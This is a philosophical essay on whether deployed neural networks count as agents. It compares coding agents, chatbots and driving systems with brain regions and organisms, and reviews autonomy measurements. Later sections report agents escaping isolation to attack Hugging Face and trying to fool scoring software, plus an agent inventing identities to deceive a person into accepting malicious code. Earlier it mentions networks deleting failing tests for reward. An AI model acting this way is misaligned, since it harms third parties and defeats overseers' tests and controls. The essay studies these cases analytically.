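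In 2022 Butlin concluded that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs during training never affect its later inputs. That conclusion doesn't extend to a coding system whose developer rewards the results of long sequences of tool use, because reading an error message during such training does affect what comes next. On his account, that system could have a goal.

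### A profile instead of a verdict

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes the stronger claim that systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase. For example, a chess program that learned how positions change and which positions are valuable would move its rook because of where the move leads.

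In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) thinks this describes only a sophisticated way of pursuing goals. The brain also calculates outcomes when it controls a movement, and a person may have no access to those calculations. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in a less demanding way.

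Dung's account of agency has five dimensions: acting for reasons, goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning. A system may score high on one and low on another. Autonomy here includes starting to act without being prompted by someone else and relying more on what one has learned than on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has little efficacy but scores high on the other four dimensions.

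On this account, the coding system has goals in the weak sense that attributing goals to it helps people predict what it does. It can edit files itself, so it has more efficacy than a chatbot that only answers. It plans, at least over the length of a repair. It scores low on starting its own activity, since Dung counts ChatGPT as inactive until somebody prompts it. A developer could add a timer that runs the system every morning, but then the timer would start the work. The system's ability to reflect on reasons is the hardest to score, because text that evaluates a reason may have little effect on what the system does.

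Dung's profile is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. However, it does not establish whose goal a system is pursuing, because two systems with the same profile could have acquired their goals in very different ways.

### Goals from training, evolution and upbringing

The obvious objection to Butlin is that the developer chose the reward. If training makes a network try to pass tests, the developer gave it that goal, much as a householder sets a thermostat. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe agents as systems that things can be "up to". Whether a Mars rover explores is not up to the rover, however well it avoids rocks. They also require an agent's conduct to be authentic, meaning that it reflects what that individual has experienced and learned, without outside manipulation.

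Animals, like neural networks, did not choose their basic goals. Natural selection gave them hunger, and parents teach children to value honesty long before the children can judge whether they should. If a system's own goals had to originate inside it, no person or animal would have any. A goal can therefore come from outside a system and still be its own.

Butlin compares learning with natural selection in more detail. In both, something produces outputs that affect an environment, and feedback determines which features persist. But selection changes populations of organisms, while learning changes an individual. Training a network resembles selection in that it starts from random weights with no inherited drives, and it resembles learning in that it changes a single system.

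Unlike evolution, a developer has intentions for the system, but this difference matters less than it may seem. A sheepdog still wants to chase sheep even though a farmer bred and trained it to serve the farmer's purposes.

A more important difference between upbringing and training is that children can argue with a rule, test it and drop it, whereas a reward in training changes a network's weights whether or not the network has any means of assessing the reward. Mumford describes how slowly human agency develops. Around the age of four or five, children begin to understand that other people have minds of their own and to remember past events as sequences. They can make complex plans only in adolescence, as long connections to the frontal lobe mature. Throughout these years they act, make mistakes and hear what others think of them.

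Parents' control also usually fades as a child grows up, but a developer can continue to replace a network's goals by retraining it, or withdraw it altogether. This counts against the network being self-governing, because a system that cannot protect or revise its goals has little control over what it will pursue later, though it may still have goals now. An animal's goals are also tied to its survival, while a network's need not be.

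*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which a system tries to bring about, from a success metric, which measures how good a state is. A person's target state may be eating an ice cream, while the metric is the reward signal that this produces in the brain. In training, the developer supplies the metric, but the target states depend on what the network learns and can surprise the developer. If a network learns to delete failing tests because deletion earned a reward, it would be odd to call deleting tests the developer's goal, since the developer chose the metric but did not want the outcome.

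In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) built a simulated fruit fly with vision, smell and jointed legs, and trained it without an external task. Ten times a second, a network chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming, and a fixed controller moved the joints. Different versions learned from 20 internal drives, including curiosity about what they could not predict and a tendency to seek varied experiences.

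The researchers compared the results with recordings from real flies, in which activity in one brain region weakly predicts a left or right turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead. Several of the simulated flies also developed internal states that predicted their turns seconds in advance. The simulated fly that best matched the recordings overall had a drive that rewards a set of distinct behaviours whose effects are easy to tell apart. The researchers did not specify when that fly should turn or where it should go, but they wrote all 20 drives, and natural selection shaped the drives of real flies. Particular goals can therefore arise within a system even when its general drive came from outside.

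### Whether language models have stable preferences

A language model's goals are harder to find than a simulated fly's, because a model can write as if it wanted almost anything. One approach is to look for preferences that persist across many questions. In *Utility Engineering*, a preprint from 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two possible outcomes and tested whether the choices fitted a single scale of value.

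On their statistical model, each outcome x has an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the scale into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If x is better by exactly the combined spread, which is the square root in the formula, the chance is about 84%. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit badly, because no scale can contain a circle.

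Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices fitted such scales well, and that larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. Some scales were disturbing because they ranked lives in certain countries above lives in others. If these preferences are real, they are another case of training producing something that developers presumably did not intend.

Other evidence suggests that preferences found in this way can depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined the apparent cultural values of leading models in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). The models' answers varied considerably with the format of the question, and instructions to answer from a particular cultural viewpoint had erratic effects. A forced choice between two outcomes also makes a model with no preference name one of them, so a slight bias in the question's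 wording could look like a value.

Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that a model has no preferences, because people are sensitive to it as well. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it, but only 22% chose the same option when it was described as leaving 400 people to die. Psychologists concluded that people form some preferences partly in response to the question, and this may be true of models to a greater extent.

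A system's behavior over a long task is better evidence than its answers to a questionnaire, but it can be hard to interpret. Mumford recounts an experiment in which Anthropic put a model in charge of an office vending machine. It was supposed to make money and meet employees' requests. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, the model ordered a stock of them and lost money. It may have had a stronger tendency to please employees than to make money, or it may have overestimated the demand for tungsten.

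A stricter experiment would run one network in several runtimes and vary how much work each choice takes. If the network leaves tests alone in all of them, even when deleting a test would save many steps, that would be good evidence that the network itself has a preference. If it protects tests in one runtime and deletes them in another, the preference belongs at most to a particular combination of network and runtime. This second result is a real possibility for at least some preferences, given the evidence that models are sensitive to format. Current findings therefore support the view that models have tendencies that often persist, but not that a fixed set of values underlies every answer.

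### Which candidate makes the decision

If a preference appears in thousands of unrelated conversations, the weights are the natural place to look for its source, since the conversations share little else. But the weights don't make individual decisions, such as correcting the rounding in one program, because the same weights lead to different repairs in other programs. Similarly, a person makes her own choices even when her caution helps to explain them.

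The running instance is a better candidate for the decision-maker because it combines the weights with the facts of this repair, but it may not last until the decision is carried out. If the work takes hundreds of steps, the runtime may replace the early text with a summary or give part of the job to another network. A different network can then make an edit based on a plan from an hour earlier.

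Chalmers's theory of conversation threads fits this case well because a thread can survive a change of network. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains such virtual entities with the example of an online shopping cart. The cart is real even though no single machine contains it and computers in several countries may store and update it. A customer who adds a book on Monday can still find it there on Tuesday. Chalmers also draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories for work and home. Similarly, one network can take part in many conversations that share no memories.

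Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of the conversation and neglects the experience of it. But the mechanics determine who decides. If two networks in one thread have different tendencies, the choice of repair depends on which one the runtime is running at that moment. The thread carries the plan forward, but an instance has to make each choice.

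Chalmers says that a thread has at least "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that people can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really does. A thread could then be the right thing to describe as wanting the test to pass without being a decision-maker in any deeper sense.

The character that a model adopts is another candidate for the one who decides. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) compares the model to a simulator that can generate many characters. If the developer's instructions describe a careful engineer, for example, the network produces what such an engineer would write. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that these characters exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions that carry over from one moment to the next. A more modest version of the view is only that it is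 useful to treat characters as if they had minds. Others consider the characters illusions.

Characters help to explain choices. If the instructions described a reckless contractor instead, the same weights might well produce a different repair. But the description affects the repair by changing the text that the network processes. Once we know how the instance responds to that text, the character explains nothing more. It is better understood as a pattern in the instance's choices than as a second decision-maker. Something similar may be true of a person's character, which is one reason the realist view is hard to dismiss.

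None of these candidates can repair the test without the runtime. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) argues that people should be cautious about saying a simple chatbot believes a pot is full of water, because the chatbot cannot check. Less caution is needed as engineers add cameras, tools and the ability to act. Similarly, a network can only predict that the repair will work unless it has a runtime, which lets it run the test and try something else if the test fails.

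The network with its runtime is therefore the best single candidate for what decides how to carry out the repair, because it produces the options, chooses among them, acts and responds to the result. Within that system, the running instance contributes most to the choice. The programmer and the developer still set the goal and the limits, so the system decides much more about means than about ends. The division of decisions within the system can also change. If the developer trains the network to stop at the right time and then removes the 50-step limit, the running instance takes over the decision about when to stop, although the programmer may not notice any difference.

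## How deployed neural networks compare with a brain region

Many deployed networks decide less than the coding system that repaired the invoice program. An image classifier in a factory labels each photographed part as sound or faulty. A ranking system orders the posts in a social media feed or the products in an online shop. A chatbot writes replies, a driving system steers a taxi, and some companies run groups of AI agents that work for days. The systems around these networks differ too much for a single verdict to cover them all.

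*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, estimating the value of each available action, choosing on that basis, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A nerve cell has hardly any of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up has enough, in their view, to count as a modest agent. So does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle. The argument against network agency also requires self-maintenance and reproduction, which are not on their list, so the table below adds both.

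### Ten systems side by side

Each artificial system in the table is a network together with its usual runtime. The chatbot listed there has no tools, although many chatbots can now search the web or run code.

| System | Own loop with the world | Maintains itself | Reproduces | Source of goals | Control over starting and stopping | Learns from consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | No | No | Developer | None | Only through retraining |
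| Ranking system | Through its users | No | No | Company | None | Often, through frequent retraining |
| Chatbot without tools | Through its user | No | No | Developer and user | Ends its own replies | Within a conversation |
| Coding agent | Yes | No | Copies files in some tests | Developer and user, but forms sub-goals | Often stops itself, seldom starts itself | Within a task, or longer with saved notes |
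| Driving system | Yes | Barely | No | Developer and passenger | Can stop the car | Mostly through retraining |
| Long-running group of agents | Yes | No | Copies files in some tests | Operators, but members give each other sub-goals | Members can stop, operators start them | Within a run, through shared messages |
| V1, the primary visual cortex | Partly | Its cells do | No | The animal | None | Yes, with signals from elsewhere |
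| Mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a mate | Evolution, bodily needs and learning | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Evolution and metabolism | Yes | A little |
| Virus | Only inside a cell | No | Only inside a cell | None of its own | None | Only over generations |

A system has a loop if its output changes its next input. The classifier has no loop, because the factory may discard a part labelled as faulty, but the next photograph shows a different part anyway. A ranking system has one, because people can click only on what it has shown them, and it later receives those clicks as data. V1 helps to steer the eyes, which changes its input, but other regions steer them too. A virus has a loop only inside a cell, and even there the loop arguably belongs to the infected cell.

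Among the artificial systems, the driving system comes closest to maintaining itself. Some driverless taxis go to a depot when their batteries run low, much as a hungry animal looks for food. But engineers built in this behaviour, and people at the depot clean and repair the car. The mouse also depends on food it did not make, but it finds, eats and digests it without help.

People can copy any of the artificial systems. Only agents with suitable tools have copied model files themselves, nearly always in tests where they were told to.

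The table's entries for goals are the most open to dispute. Chai and Railton note that people set the final goals of most present AI systems, as when a passenger chooses a taxi's destination or an engineer chooses a coding agent's task. The system can form only plans and sub-goals. A mouse did not choose to need food either, but it can switch goals without being told to. The table lists the virus as having no goals of its own because, although natural selection has shaped its genes for spreading, the particle has no means of pursuing anything.

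V1 is active throughout the animal's life, so the entry "none" under starting and stopping means only that V1 cannot start or stop a task. A coding agent can stop a task, though a person or a timer usually has to start it. A mouse may move because of noise or hunger, without anyone first giving it a task.

Saying that the bacterium learns "a little" is a compromise. *E. coli* uses a simple memory to compare the present concentration of a nutrient with that of a few seconds ago, but Solé and colleagues include learning among the things that single cells can do. A driving system's weights usually stay fixed during a trip, and the company trains the next version on recordings of many trips. Companies often retrain ranking systems much sooner, on recent clicks.

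The classifier has the most in common with V1. In the first column, the coding agent and the driving system look more like the bacterium, but in the second column, no artificial system resembles the bacterium or the mouse.

### How long AI systems work without help

Most of the evidence about operational autonomy comes from coding agents, partly because people use them so much. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

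Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The durations did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the growth.

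How long a network works without interruption is a poor guide to who is in control. A faster network could do the same work in less time and so appear less autonomous. Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They intervene when something seems wrong instead of checking every step in advance.

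Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains the model to ask clarifying questions, but cautions that it may not ask them at the right moments.

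Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by systems that its customers had built. Claude classified the actions, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The researchers could not see how separate actions fitted together or whether someone checked the results later, so this figure does not measure how much control people had over a whole task.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how difficult a task a system can complete. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the difficulty of a task is the time that a human expert needs for it. METR fits a curve to each system's results, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Such a curve can take the form

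P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human's time, h is the horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 5 hours and b is 1. The system would then complete a third of 10-hour tasks, but it would reach 80% success only on tasks of 75 minutes or less.

A horizon of 5 hours refers to tasks that take people about 5 hours, not to how long a system can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's tasks mostly involve software, come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically, whereas much real work depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

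One of the method's developers describes further limits in a post for METR (2026). Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes. None of the tasks involves interacting with a person. Even a horizon of three years would not show whether a future system needed no manager or as much guidance as a human employee.

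OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in real work over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks its agents completed successfully. The hours are again an estimate of how long a person would take. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. A small correction counts the same as a completely new plan, and the share does not measure how many of the tasks would have succeeded without help.

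By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, but this ratio measures how much the agents ran, not how independently they worked. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Such a system might still choose its questions to serve a goal the company had given it.

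A system could score well on all these measures while pursuing only assigned goals. Two incidents in July 2026, in which AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do, are better evidence about goals.

### What AI agents did without being asked

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

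Faults in the test made many of the tasks impossible. The agents looked for ways to fool the scoring software, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The system labelled 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group (an agent could have several motives). METR did not check these labels in detail.

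The agents did several things that V1 cannot. They chose new methods and assigned each other parts of the work, and many continued after noting that the attack was outside their task. Yet the project grew out of tasks that OpenAI had set, so the agents chose the method but not the goal, like an employee who falsifies sales figures to meet a target.

The wish to help other agents is harder to explain by the instructions, since some agents gave up their own chance of success to help. One researcher suggested to METR that training agents to collaborate in certain situations might have caused this behaviour, but METR did not investigate this. If training was the cause, helping others could still be the agents' own goal, but they would not have set it themselves.

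The incident is weak evidence that the agents cared about keeping themselves running. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, often because they believed they could no longer pass the test. One hesitated because it had a large computing budget left, but other agents persuaded it. They may have valued continuing to run only as a means to pass the test. Pressure from other agents could also explain their choices, and their written reasoning may not reflect the real cause.

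The group kept some of its knowledge when members stopped, because agents passed on notes and stored backups. But it could not replace its members. On 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and the group's activity soon fell sharply. This is why the table does not list such a group as maintaining itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unrequested actions on a smaller scale in its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with several models, for which AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a real person to accept malicious code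 into a public software project, but the person refused.

AISI concluded that the agent did this to complete its assigned task, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That doesn't fully explain the behavior, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agent thought the exercise was fictional, so it is also unclear how willing the agent would be to deceive people it knew were real.

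In both incidents, agents set their own sub-goals, some of which their operators would have forbidden. Neither incident is good evidence that an agent set its own final goal or worked to preserve itself. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers had removed safeguards and many of the tasks were hard or impossible.

### Where the comparison breaks down

V1, the primary visual cortex, belongs to one animal, and that animal's needs determine whether V1 is working well. A deployed neural network can run as many instances at once, and about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running the same one. Because one network can help a hospital and a fraudster at the same time, it does not serve the needs of a single larger system, and the standard for its success varies between running instances.

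Operators can also pause a running instance and resume it on another machine, whereas V1 would die within minutes of losing its blood supply. This makes a network easier to preserve than V1, though it still relies on people to preserve it.

Comparing a neural network with the primary visual cortex (V1) underestimates how much the network's role can grow without any change to the network itself. A developer can turn a chatbot into a simple coding agent within a day by connecting it to a command line, without changing its weights. V1's connections, by contrast, form mostly before birth and in early life. Surgeons have given a few blind volunteers implants that send camera signals to V1, but the volunteers typically see only spots of light.

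In other respects, the comparison is too generous to the network. Unlike a network with fixed weights, V1 is living tissue and keeps learning while it works.

V1 is also part of a system that balances many needs at once. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over long periods, as a mouse does when it raids a pantry day after day. The essay compares the study of agency with the early study of vision. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple" cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges and "complex" cells that combine information across space. Computer scientists then tried to build machine vision from separate parts, such as one for detecting edges and another for judging shape from shading. For decades, these systems failed when the lighting changed or something partly hid an object.

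According to The Transmitter, agency may be similar, and the hardest problem may be how several competing objectives together produce behaviour. A mouse has to weigh hunger against the risk of meeting a cat. A coding agent usually has one task, and a planning module alone would not give it a competing objective. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did weigh their own scores against requests from others, which is a small step towards balancing several objectives.

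### Component or agent

A component, such as V1, is a part whose output leads to action only through a larger system and which succeeds or fails by that system's standard. A system can be both a component and an agent, like the sailor in the engine room, but for most deployed systems one of the two words is more informative.

The comparison with a brain region works best for an image classifier, which is a component of a larger system. Chai and Railton observe that such networks do not usually count as agents, because they only predict and categorise. Even Franklin and Graesser's loose definition of an agent excludes the factory's classifier, since its labels do not affect which images it receives next.

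A ranking network is also a component, but the service that keeps retraining it is a better candidate for agency. If users began to avoid posts with sensational headlines, training on the new clicks would move those posts down the feed without anyone rewriting the software. The service would therefore pass at least the simplest version of Kenton and colleagues' causal test. On Butlin's account, a ranking network that learned only to predict the next click has no goal, but one trained by reward to keep people returning for months could have one, even if the two produced very similar feeds.

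A chatbot without tools is a borderline case. Its words can persuade a person to act, and the person's answer becomes its next input, so it meets Franklin and Graesser's definition while the conversation lasts. It also meets Dennett's criterion, because people can predict it fairly well by treating it as having beliefs and desires. But it can affect things outside the conversation only through the user, and it learns what happened only if the user reports back. It is therefore better described as a component, especially when it answers a single question.

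A driving system is better described as an agent. It senses the road, acts on what it senses and changes what it will sense next, which meets Franklin and Graesser's definition. It also has a high degree of operational autonomy, because it has to respond to a child in the road before anyone could advise it. It may fail the causal test if its weights are fixed, and on Butlin's account it could have goals only if it learned from the results of its own driving.

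A coding agent meets more of the definitions of "agent" than the network alone, which remains a component. It acts in a loop, it can change its approach when it finds that a command has a new effect, and training by reward on long tasks may have given it goals in Butlin's sense. Its reliance on a runtime should not disqualify it. A slime mould, a large single-celled organism, can find a short path between food sources in a maze. Solé and colleagues attribute the solution to the organism and the maze together, but the mould is still what moves. The coding agent does fail the definition of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and there is little evidence that it is self-governing.

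The members of a long-running group are agents in the same sense as a single coding agent. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. The group that attacked Hugging Face had coordinators and a common aim, but its members sometimes came into conflict, and it shrank quickly when many runs ended. Describing it as many agents that cooperated for a few days explains its behaviour at least as well as describing it as a single agent. The case for calling a group an agent would be stronger if it kept the same aim while all its members changed, as a company can.
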